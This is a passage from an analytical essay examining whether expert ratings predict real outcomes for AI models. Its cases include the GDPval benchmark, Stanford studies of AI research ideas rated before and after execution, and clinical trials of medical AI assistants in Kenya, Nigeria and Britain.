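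Some of the assumptions disadvantage the model. The expert in the formula throws away every losing draft and starts again, whereas a real expert would often correct it. The researchers also left out the time that companies spend reviewing human work and the chance that the human work is itself unusable.

### How bad the losing work was

A loss in GDPval can mean anything from a slightly less helpful report to dangerous advice. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts in the same occupations how bad GPT-5's losing deliverables were. The last column below gives the experts' answers as shares of all GPT-5's work, treating the 61% of comparisons it did not win as losses.

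| Second expert's judgement | Share of losing deliverables | Rough share of all deliverables |
|---|---|---|
| The model's version was better after all | 23% | 14% |
| Usable, but the human's was stronger | 48% | 29% |
| Bad and not fit for use | 26% | 16% |
| Catastrophic | 3% | 2% |

"Catastrophic" covered work that would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real life, such as a wrong diagnosis, a recommendation to commit fraud or an insult to a customer.

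GPT-5's win rate was 39%, but if the client needs only a usable deliverable, about 82% of its work would pass, and the speed-up would be 2.2 instead of 1.12. Changing the definition of success makes almost as much difference as replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5.

The win rate counts a loss caused by a catastrophic error the same as a loss caused by a slightly dull paragraph. Suppose a new model wins 60% of comparisons, up from 39% for the old one, but 6% of its losses are catastrophic instead of 3%. Catastrophic deliverables would rise from about 18 per 1,000 to 24, yet a company choosing by win rate would pick the new model.

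The study covered only deliverables that lost their comparisons, so it could not find catastrophic errors in those that won. A confidently written report based on a wrong assumption might well win. The study also didn't rate the severity of errors in the professionals' own work, though people make serious errors too, such as wrong diagnoses.

### How costly an error has to be

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Readers can use their figures to calculate how large that cost would have to be to cancel the saving.

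GPT-5 saves $54 per task, and about 1.8% of its deliverables are catastrophic. If reviewers miss one in ten of those, a catastrophic draft gets through about once in every 550 tasks. The company saves about $30,000 over those tasks, so an average loss of that size per missed draft would cancel the savings. The table extends this to other miss rates, and to a model with GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate, assuming 3% of the deliverables that lose the comparison are still catastrophic.

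| Share of catastrophic drafts that reviewers miss | Break-even cost of an error, GPT-5 | Break-even cost of an error, model at 84.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $30,000 | $485,000 |
| 50% | $6,300 | $97,000 |
| 100% | $3,300 | $49,000 |

Few errors in a shift schedule or product description would cost $30,000, but many errors in a treatment plan or a bid to buy a company would. Newer models look far safer in this table because they lose less often and save more on each task. But the last column depends heavily on the 3% figure, which comes from a 2025 model. If a newer model's remaining failures are harder to spot, reviewers will also miss more of them.

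Ordinary bad work may cost more in total than dangerous work because it is more common. About 16% of GPT-5's deliverables were unfit for use but not dangerous. If reviewers missed one in ten of these, an average cost of about $3,800 per missed deliverable would erase the saving. A fair comparison would subtract the cost of the errors experts make when they work alone, but GDPval includes no estimate of that cost.

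### Tasks with less explanation

GDPval's requests are also clearer than many real ones. Graders rated 89% of the 220 tasks as well specified, and the model gets everything it needs at the start. A finance director is more likely to ask for "something on the merger by Thursday" and expect the analyst to know which merger it is, which files to use and how long the document should be.

To test this, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Expert graders then compared GPT-5's work with the professionals' again. GPT-5 did worse than before, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

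The main win rate doesn't measure this weakness, because it comes only from tasks with full instructions. A new model could gain 10 points by following long requests more exactly, without getting any better at vague ones. A model that learned to ask good questions would get no credit, since it has one attempt at each GDPval task and nobody to ask. The ratings are therefore a surrogate measured on a different population of tasks from the client's work.

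GDPval also excludes work that requires talking to colleagues, using a company's own software or knowing things nobody has written down. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI acknowledged that most jobs involve more than a written list of tasks.

### Do businesses use the models more where ratings rise?

In *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026), Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar of OpenAI's economic research team compared GDPval with real-world data. They studied companies on ChatGPT's two business plans. Between 20 April and 22 November, weekly requests to OpenAI's most capable reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active user, while all requests rose 1.4-fold, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026).

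Mokski and Sarkar then looked at 19 kinds of department, such as engineering, sales and administration. For each, they compared how much GPT-5.6 had improved on GDPval with how fast the most capable models' share of use had grown. The correlation was 0.34.

Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in usage growth that GDPval gains explain, which is about 12%. With only 19 departments, even that is uncertain. The usual method for a confidence interval converts the correlation to a scale on which its errors are roughly normal:

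z = ½ ln[(1 + 0.34) / (1 − 0.34)] = 0.354

The standard error of z is 1/√(19 − 3) = 0.25, so the 95% interval for z runs from −0.136 to 0.844, which converts to a correlation between −0.14 and 0.69. The data are therefore consistent with a fairly strong relationship, no relationship or a slightly negative one. To detect a true correlation of 0.34 reliably, the researchers would have needed about 66 departments.

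The true correlation could be stronger than 0.34. If the study used the 220 open tasks, each department's GDPval gain would be based on only about a dozen of them, and random error in the gains tends to weaken a correlation. The observed correlation could also be an artefact. Technical staff use the most capable models more than others do. If they also adopt new models faster for unrelated reasons, a model that happened to improve most on technical tasks would produce the same pattern.

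All 19 points concern the same new model, so the analysis is closer to splitting one drug trial by hospital than to comparing 19 trials, and it does not yet test trial-level surrogacy. It can suggest that departments with larger rating gains also had larger gains in use, but it can't show whether the next model with a higher win rate will be used more, let alone do more good.

Use is itself only a surrogate for success. Doctors widely prescribed encainide and flecainide until a trial found that the drugs increased deaths. Employees may use a model because their company has made it the default or because a manager tracks how often they use it. Bad work can even increase the number of requests, since an accountant may have to ask four times to get a correct table. People also choose models partly by how good the output looks, which is what expert graders judge. If both groups mistake polish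 for quality, ratings and use will rise together while results stay the same.

Still, usage provides some information that ratings don't. People who work with a model every week find out about some of its mistakes, and may stop using it for tasks that went wrong. Mokski and Sarkar suggested only that benchmarks may help to forecast usage, and acknowledged that other factors matter too.

### Whether real-world data come too late

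OpenAI's main argument for GDPval is that the alternatives are too slow. Patwardhan and colleagues call adoption, usage and economic growth "lagging indicators", because companies took years or decades to reorganise around electricity and computers. A benchmark can measure a model's abilities as soon as the model exists. It also avoids having to work out how much of a change in growth was due to AI.

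Recent economic data fit this argument. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. The effects on employment and overall productivity appeared small so far. Productivity statistics alone would have shown little difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, although the newer model was plainly far more capable.

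But the same data are also consistent with win rates overstating how useful the models are, since slow adoption and disappointing results both produce small effects at first. The comparison with electricity can't show which explanation is right, because economists chose that example knowing that the benefits eventually arrived.

The argument also supports a narrower claim than OpenAI has sometimes made. Tejal Patwardhan told Axios (*Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, 2025) that GDPval was "a way to measure how our models perform in the real world". Its tasks come from real jobs, which makes it far more relevant to office work than an exam would be, but it measures how experts rate a first draft written from full instructions.

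There are also many outcomes between an expert's rating and national productivity, and most of them don't take decades to appear. A company could randomly give staff drafts from an old or a new model and record within weeks whether they sent the work, how long they spent correcting it and whether the client found a mistake. The final result of a merger report would still take years to appear, but the result of a customer reply, a shift schedule or a staff manual would take days.

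## Research ideas rated before and after they were carried out

There are no outcomes to compare with GDPval's ratings, but two linked studies at Stanford University collected both ratings and outcomes for research ideas. In the first, experts judged a language model's ideas more novel than those of human researchers. In the second, 43 researchers carried out ideas of both kinds, after which the AI ideas were no longer rated higher.

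### Rating the proposals

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 natural language processing researchers to each propose a new way of prompting a language model, on topics such as reducing bias or solving maths problems. Each writer earned $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best-rated ideas, and spent 5.5 hours on average. Of the 49, 37 came up with their idea on the spot. On average, the writers ranked their ideas in about the top 43% of their past ideas, so these were probably not their best.

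The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. For each topic, the system found related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas, removed duplicates, and ranked the remaining 200 or so by comparing them in pairs. One group of 49 AI ideas came from the top of this ranking, and one of the researchers picked another 49 by hand. A language model then rewrote all the proposals, including the human ones, in the same style.

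Seventy-nine experts wrote 298 reviews without knowing the source of each proposal, scoring the ideas from 1 to 10. The top-ranked AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty, and the human ideas averaged 4.84. This difference was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The AI ideas also scored slightly higher for expected effectiveness (5.47 against 5.13), but that difference was not significant in any of the three tests.

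### Carrying out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) signed up 66 researchers for the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. Each chose preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without learning whether a person or a model had written it. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, for $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method.

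Forty-three of the 66 finished, 24 with AI ideas and 19 with human ones. They spent an average of 93.7 hours on each AI idea and 112.6 on each human idea. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know which ideas came from AI and which from humans, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code. The table compares the scores of the 43 ideas before and after they were carried out.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | AI lead, before | AI lead, after |
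|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | +0.87 | −0.17 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | +1.25 | −0.59 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | +1.17 | −0.66 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | +0.79 | −0.56 |

Before execution, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas' scores then fell significantly more on all four. After execution, the human ideas scored higher on every measure, but none of these differences was significant when each idea counted as one data point.

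In a test by Si and colleagues that counted each review separately, the human ideas were significantly better on everything except novelty. That test exaggerates the evidence because it treats reviews of the same project as independent. The 95% confidence interval for effectiveness, calculated from the published p-value for single ideas, runs from the AI ideas being about 1.7 points worse to 0.4 points better. The studies therefore give good evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

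### Why the first ratings were too high

Many reviewers of the proposals judged how good the paper would be if the method worked, instead of guessing how the experiments would turn out. One wrote of an AI idea for reducing bias, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper", but added that the method might well fail. After execution, the project averaged 4.0 overall, which on the review form means rejection by a major conference.

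This way of judging favours ambitious ideas. Suppose a paper scores 3 if its method fails. One idea would score 8 if it worked but has a 20% chance of working, so its expected score is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.0. Another would score only 6 but has a 60% chance of working, so its expected score is 4.8. A reviewer who assumes success will prefer the first. In the original study, overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement but only 0.10 with feasibility.

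Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method worked, and they noticed faults in the experiments that earlier reviewers had missed. One elaborate method for producing empathetic replies did little better than a basic empathy prompt. In other projects, the measures of success were unusual, the methods were compared only with weak alternatives, or the work needed too much computing power.

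None of this explains why reviewers overrated only the AI ideas, while their average guess about the effectiveness of the human ideas was almost exactly right. One likely reason is how the system chose its ideas. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that the AI system sampled many ideas, while each person contributed one. Picking the most convincing of 200 proposals tends to select those that look better than they are.

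In a test, the system's ranking method had correctly distinguished accepted conference papers from rejected ones 71% of the time. But researchers had already tried the ideas in those papers, and many ideas that failed would never have become papers. The test therefore gave little information about whether the method could identify ideas that wouldn't work.

The kind of ideas AI produces may also be easy to overrate. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) found that for nine newer models, a need to connect separate lines of work was the motivation for 47 to 64% of ideas, compared with 12% of human ideas. A new combination can look original on paper, but it usually takes an experiment to show whether the parts work together.

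Automated judges can make similar mistakes. In *HindSight* (2026), ideas that a language model rated as more novel were less likely to resemble later research (a correlation of −0.29). *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compared 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with untested rewrites of them. A judge that saw only the text preferred the rewrite in ten cases.

### Other explanations

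The researchers who carried out the ideas made about three changes per idea in both groups, all to experimental details. In six AI ideas, they replaced the planned human evaluation, often by experts or native speakers, with automatic scoring to save time and money. They did this to none of the human ideas. This change might have weakened the AI ideas, but leaving out those six barely affects the drop in effectiveness scores, which is 1.92 points without them and 1.88 for the full group.

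Researchers carrying out AI ideas also spent 17% less time. Less work could have hurt the results, or they may have stopped sooner because the method clearly wasn't working. Reviewers gave the two groups nearly identical scores for code quality and for faithfulness to the original idea, which counts against careless execution as the main cause. Stricter reviewers in the second study can't explain the result, because they would have marked down both groups.

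A third of the researchers dropped out, which could have biased the comparison despite random assignment if people were more likely to abandon bad ideas from one source. Si and colleagues attribute only one of the 23 departures to the idea itself, which was too vague to carry out, and the rest to personal reasons.

Regression to the mean is a more serious problem. If a noisy score is unusually high, the next measurement will tend to be lower. The AI ideas that researchers carried out had an average expected effectiveness score of 6.00, compared with 5.48 for all 49 top-ranked AI ideas and 5.57 for the hand-picked group. The human ideas they carried out averaged 4.83, slightly below the 5.10 average for all 49 human ideas.

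Measured from the full-group averages, the AI ideas fell by 1.35 points and the human ideas by 0.32. This shrinks the difference between the two falls from 1.8 points to about 1.0, just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.07). Chance could therefore account for nearly half of the effectiveness result. It explains much less of the novelty result, where the same adjustment reduces the difference only from 1.04 to 0.93.

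### What the studies say about ratings as a surrogate

Here the intervention is getting ideas from a model instead of a person, the surrogate is the rating of the proposal, and the later endpoint is the rating of the finished project. Few studies of AI work have randomised the intervention and measured both endpoints. For effectiveness, the relative effect, which is the effect on the later endpoint divided by the effect on the surrogate, is −0.66/1.17, or about −0.56. The ratio would have been close to 1 if the first ratings had been accurate forecasts.

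But this is a single comparison between two sources of ideas, so it can't give a trial-level R² or show whether ratings would correctly rank two language models. It also isn't a clear case of the surrogate paradox, because the reversal could be due to chance and better-rated ideas did not reliably do better when carried out.

Within each group, the first ratings said little about which ideas would succeed:

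| Measure | Correlation between first and second ratings, AI ideas | Correlation, human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | −0.09 | 0.16 |

These figures are very uncertain because there were so few ideas. The 95% confidence interval for effectiveness runs from about −0.25 to 0.54 for AI ideas and from −0.44 to 0.47 for human ones, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The ratings were also noisy. When Si and colleagues split the original reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed on which ideas belonged in the top or bottom quarter only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

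The later endpoint is also an expert rating, though a better-informed one, especially for effectiveness, where reviewers are asked whether the results beat those of established methods. But a good review of a four-page paper doesn't show that other researchers will use the method, and both sets of reviewers could have the same tastes.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, avoided this problem by using measured results. They took pairs of competing methods from published papers and asked experts which method in each pair had scored better on standard tests. On 45 difficult pairs, the majority view of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Individual experts agreed with their panel's majority 75% of the time, little more than the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random.

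A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs got 64.4% of the same pairs right, so the descriptions contained some useful information. Wen and colleagues also tested it on 33 comparisons between ideas from the execution study and the standard methods they were meant to beat. It got 21 right (63.6%), which could easily be luck.

### Newer models

The 2026 follow-ups each test part of the finding, but none has had experts rate ideas from people and from a newer model and then had randomly assigned researchers carry them out. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated only the rating stage, using six models, most of them small and four released in 2026. Eleven reviewers scored 96 AI proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without knowing which was which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the AI proposals averaged 50 for expected success and the papers averaged 71. The gap in presentation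 was only 4 points.

Reviewers may have become more sceptical of AI ideas, but the comparison was also harder for the models. The human ideas came from papers whose authors had already carried them out, rather than from people asked for an idea on short notice. Reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals and 39% of the papers as AI-written, and may have given the AI proposals lower scores for that reason. In a small test for the original study, experts could not tell the restyled AI proposals from human ones.

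AI ideas have done better when the models could learn from results. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4.5 models and GPT-5 propose ideas, test them automatically and use the results to propose more. On one task, training a small model to do maths, the best AI method reached 69.4% accuracy, just ahead of the best student on a Stanford course (68.8%). On the other task, the best AI method cut the training time of a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 minutes, while the best human entry on a public leaderboard took 2.1 minutes.

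With a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, the AI methods won more clearly. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared the model's methods for reducing faults such as deception in small models with 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which there were human ideas. However, the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the best AI method came from about 150 attempts. Nobody rated the ideas beforehand, so the study can't show whether experts would have recognised the good ones.

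*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested whether models can judge their own plans. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, proposed experiments in sets of five and ranked them. AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments. A model's top-ranked experiment was more likely than a random pick to be the one that AI auditors later valued most, but there was no evidence that it was a better choice than the experiment the model had written down first.

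## Clinicians' ratings of medical AI and what happened to patients

The studies of research ideas mostly used another expert's opinion as the later endpoint. Medicine offers a more independent endpoint, whether patients recover, but evaluators of medical AI still often rely on clinicians' opinions. In *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare*, Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025) call human evaluation the most clinically relevant method, but warn that it is expensive and that experts' judgements vary.

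### Preferences and safety scores from the same clinicians

On the online platform MOOVE, clinicians compare language models' answers to medical questions without knowing which model wrote each one. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues analysed 26,804 of these preferences, from more than 736 clinicians and across 13 models. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness, with −1 or −2 meaning a clinically meaningful failure. Elhassan and colleagues concluded that preference is a poor proxy for safety.

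They based this partly on two rates, calculated from 5,168 comparisons with complete scores. The safety contradiction rate is the share of comparisons in which the clinician gave the preferred answer a lower safety score than the rejected one. The safety non-informativeness rate also counts comparisons in which the two safety scores were tied.

| Criterion | Contradiction rate | Non-informativeness rate | Ties | Preferred answer scored higher, ties excluded |
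|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 46.0% | 42.0% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 39.0% | 36.9% | 97% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 45.3% | 41.3% | 93% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% | 96% |

The last two columns follow from the first two and are much more favorable to preference ratings. When clinicians saw a difference in harmlessness, they preferred the safer answer 93% of the time. Most of the "non-informative" votes were ties, which are common on a five-point scale. If both answers are harmless, a clinician has to choose between them on other grounds, so a vote that reveals no safety difference isn't a failure. In 19.8% of comparisons, the preferred answer had no advantage on any of the safety criteria.

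Elhassan and colleagues also tested how well different features predicted the preferences, using a pseudo-R² that is 0 if the features do no better than guessing and 1 if they predict every vote perfectly. Accuracy and harmlessness together scored 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness together scored 0.588, and whether an answer refused or referred the patient elsewhere scored close to 0. They converted these figures to shares of 48% for safety and 52% for "surface" features.

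Those shares overlap heavily. All the features together scored only 0.731, far less than the sum of their separate scores, so accurate answers must also have tended to be clear and complete. Adding the surface features to the safety scores raises the figure by 0.18, and adding the safety scores to the surface features raises it by 0.14. Calling completeness a surface feature is also questionable, because an answer that leaves out a warning sign is incomplete and may be dangerous. Still, preferred answers were longer on average, so a model could earn better ratings by writing longer answers without becoming safer.

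The safety scores may agree with the preference votes partly because the same clinician gave both. A clinician who likes an answer may score it generously on everything, and an error the clinician overlooks won't count against the answer in either the vote or the score. MOOVE can therefore show that clinicians' votes mostly match their own views on safety, but not that those views are right.

### Whether preferred models failed more often

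Elhassan and colleagues plotted each model's preference ranking against its harmlessness failure rate, and their figure gives a correlation of −0.61 (−0.64 using ranks). But recalculating the correlation between preference strength and failure rate from the 12 models in their table gives −0.06 by either method.

The missing thirteenth model can't explain the gap, because no position for it would move the rank correlation beyond about −0.26. The sign of the printed figure, −0.61, is also confusing. If the figure compares preference strength with failures, it means that preferred models failed less often, which counts against the paper's conclusion. It supports the conclusion only if the calculation used rank numbers, with 1 for the most preferred model.

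A correlation near zero is consistent with the claim that preferences are a poor guide to safety, but it is weak evidence. With 12 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5. The models also answered different questions. Clinicians failed 89.9% of answers about heart tracings (ECGs) on accuracy or harmlessness, compared with 3.6% of answers about reproductive health, and only some of the models can read images. If one model answered an even mix of ECG and reproductive health questions, and an equally good model answered only reproductive health questions, their failure rates would be about 47% and 4%. This problem affects preferences less, because both answers in a comparison respond to the same question.

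The paper's main example has the same weakness. Elhassan and colleagues contrast the most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, which had a harmlessness failure rate of 18.0%, with a "more conservative" model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a rate of 7.2%. Gemini was the second most preferred, and by the Bradley-Terry formula, clinicians would choose GPT-OSS over it only 52% of the time. If the two models had faced the same questions, this would be a good example of models that are nearly tied in preference but differ greatly in safety. Because the questions were different, they may account for some of the difference in failure rates.

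Elhassan and colleagues propose reversing a vote whenever the clinician scored the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. This would change 4% to 6% of votes in the comparisons with full scores. They also recommend a simpler remedy, which is to publish failure rates next to the preference ranking. Evaluators would need to calculate those rates on the same questions for every model.

### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

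Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit, but the clinician makes every decision. The tool shows a green light if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red light before continuing.

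*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to it. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, read the records of 5,666 visits and scored each visit on four aspects of care. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error.

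| Aspect of care | Reduction in rated errors with AI Consult (95% CI) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% (22 to 41%) | 11 |
| Tests | 10% (1 to 19%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7 to 24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7 to 18%) | 14 |

All 36 clinicians who answered a survey said the tool had improved the quality of their care, but another 21 with access did not respond. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

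Some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The panel never met the patients, so a clinician who asked about allergies but didn't write down the answer would look the same as one who never asked. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their notes had a median of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for clinicians without it. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where fuller notes would help most. But the panel also found fewer unsuitable prescriptions, which longer notes alone might not explain.

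The doctors on the panel often disagreed about whether a visit involved a treatment error. Agreement between two doctors rating the same visit was only 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. As with tumour scans, random disagreement matters less than a shared bias would, such as a preference for thorough notes. Two OpenAI models graded the same records, and their grades showed even larger reductions in treatment errors, perhaps because AI Consult had led clinicians to write the kind of notes that language models rate highly.

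### Whether the study could have detected faster recovery

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small to detect such a difference. Only 39% of patients answered the call, or roughly 9,000 in the main study period. By the usual standards, detecting a fall from 4.3% to 3.8% would take about 49,000 respondents, and more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The study had about a one in four chance of detecting a real effect of that size.

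An effect this small is also about the most that anyone should have expected. If treatment errors were the only reason patients failed to recover, and each error the tool prevented was as harmful as the average one, a 13% fall in errors would lower the share of patients not feeling better by 13%, from 4.3% to about 3.7%. Korom and colleagues observed 3.8%. This result fits the ratings being a perfect surrogate, but chance could also have produced it if the ratings had nothing to do with recovery.

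More data of the same kind would not remove every doubt, because patients' behaviour can be a misleading endpoint. Of the patients who received a medicine the raters judged unsuitable, 7.9% later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only medicines judged suitable. Patients may go elsewhere when they don't get the antibiotics they wanted. An evaluator who counted it as a success when a patient didn't seek further care could end up rewarding unnecessary prescriptions.

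### A randomised trial with better follow-up

In a later trial at Penda, described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Researchers who didn't know which group the patients were in phoned them on days 3 and 14, and lost contact with only about 1%. The Gates Foundation funded the trial.

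The ratings improved again. Six experienced Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 records, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, notes and treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the tool.

The main endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return with the same symptoms, unplanned hospital care, a missed diagnosis or death. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, for instance, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. Deaths and hospital admissions were too rare to compare, with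 14 patients in one group and 17 in the other.

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. That was optimistic, because the earlier study had found only 13% fewer treatment errors. Detecting a 13% fall in treatment failures would take around 128,000 patients, with the trial's allowance for similarities between patients of the same clinician. The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely, but it can't show whether better-rated care leads to slightly better recovery.

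More specific measures gave little support to the experts' ratings. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) presents better decisions as the main success, but the evidence for them comes largely from the experts' reading of the records. With the tool, clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a high fever, compared with 79% without it. They made new diagnoses of high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults when they had the tool and 5.5% when they didn't. Neither difference was statistically significant. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

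An average can also hide large benefits to a few patients. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who credits AI Consult with helping her notice an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. "That child would have just gone home," she said. One such case could matter more than many slightly better prescriptions, and the harm prevented might not have appeared within 14 days. But we can't tell from one story how often this happens, or how often the tool leads a clinician to miss something.

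### Doctors who had examined the patient

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested whether the ratings depend on having met the patient. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined patients and wrote care plans, which they could revise after a language model commented on them. A doctor at the clinic then examined each patient independently, provided the actual treatment, and later rated both versions of the health worker's plan without being told which was which.

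The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and reported that the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. But the on-site doctors found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the revised plans were less than one percentage point better, a difference well within the range of chance. The revised plans left out slightly fewer medicines but included more tests that the doctors considered useless.

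Academic doctors who had only the written notes and test results rated the plans for 59 of the patients more highly than the on-site doctors did. The table compares the two groups' ratings for those patients.

| Effect of the model's comments | Academic doctors, from the notes | On-site doctors, who had examined the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 points | −3.6 points |
| Plans that risked short-term harm | −12.5 points | −5.0 points |
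| Plans that risked long-term harm | −8.4 points | −6.5 points |
| Revised plan judged less harmful, compared with the original | +25.4 points | −7.1 points |

The differences in the academic doctors' ratings were all statistically significant, but none of those in the on-site doctors' ratings were. The sample was small, and the results may not apply to ordinary patients because the researchers chose patients whose original plans looked especially harmful or whose ratings had changed a lot between versions.

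It is also unclear which group was right. Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more care. The academic doctors had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better, but the on-site doctors may have known that certain patients were unlikely to keep taking their tablets.

Laboratory tests provided a check independent of both groups of doctors. After reading the model's comments, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that turned out to be unnecessary (down 3.8 points) but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections (up 3.7 points) and anaemia (up 5.1 points). They were no better at testing the patients who had these conditions. For these three conditions, the on-site doctors' lukewarm view fits the evidence better than the academic doctors' enthusiasm.

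This is a particular concern for the Penda studies, because their raters also worked from notes. A note contains only what the clinician noticed and wrote down. If a health worker misses a symptom, the model's comments can't address it and a distant rater can't mark it as missing. A plan for the wrong illness can then look sensible to both the health worker and the rater, and match the model's comments. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms that the on-site doctors had recorded, its comments improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'.

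### A good answer and a good decision

An answer can also be right and still not help the person who reads it. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 1,298 British adults read medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as see a family doctor or go to hospital. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked, according to 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* (2026).

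Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition 95% of the time and the right action 56% of the time. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people using the models identified a relevant condition less than 35% of the time and the right action about 44% of the time. Their decisions were no better than the control group's.

Bean and colleagues found several reasons. People often didn't know which details to give the model. Small changes in how they asked a question led to very different answers. The models also mixed good and bad advice, and people struggled to tell which was which.

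An invented example shows why a better answer may barely help. Suppose users give the model enough detail 60% of the time, the model then gets the condition right 95% of the time, and users pick the right suggestion from its reply 60% of the time. The chance of success is

0.60 × 0.95 × 0.60 = 34%

A new model that always got the condition right would raise this only to 36%. One with the same knowledge that asked better questions, and so got enough detail 90% of the time, would raise it to 51%. An expert who compared how the models answered complete scenarios would see only the first improvement.

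The trial is a limited test of expert ratings. No experts rated the models' answers, so the models' accuracy on the full scenarios has to serve as a proxy for ratings. The participants weren't ill, and someone with a real headache may describe it better than someone reading about one, or may be too frightened to think clearly. The three models date from 2024. Newer models have more knowledge and may be better at asking questions, but researchers would have to test that with people using them.

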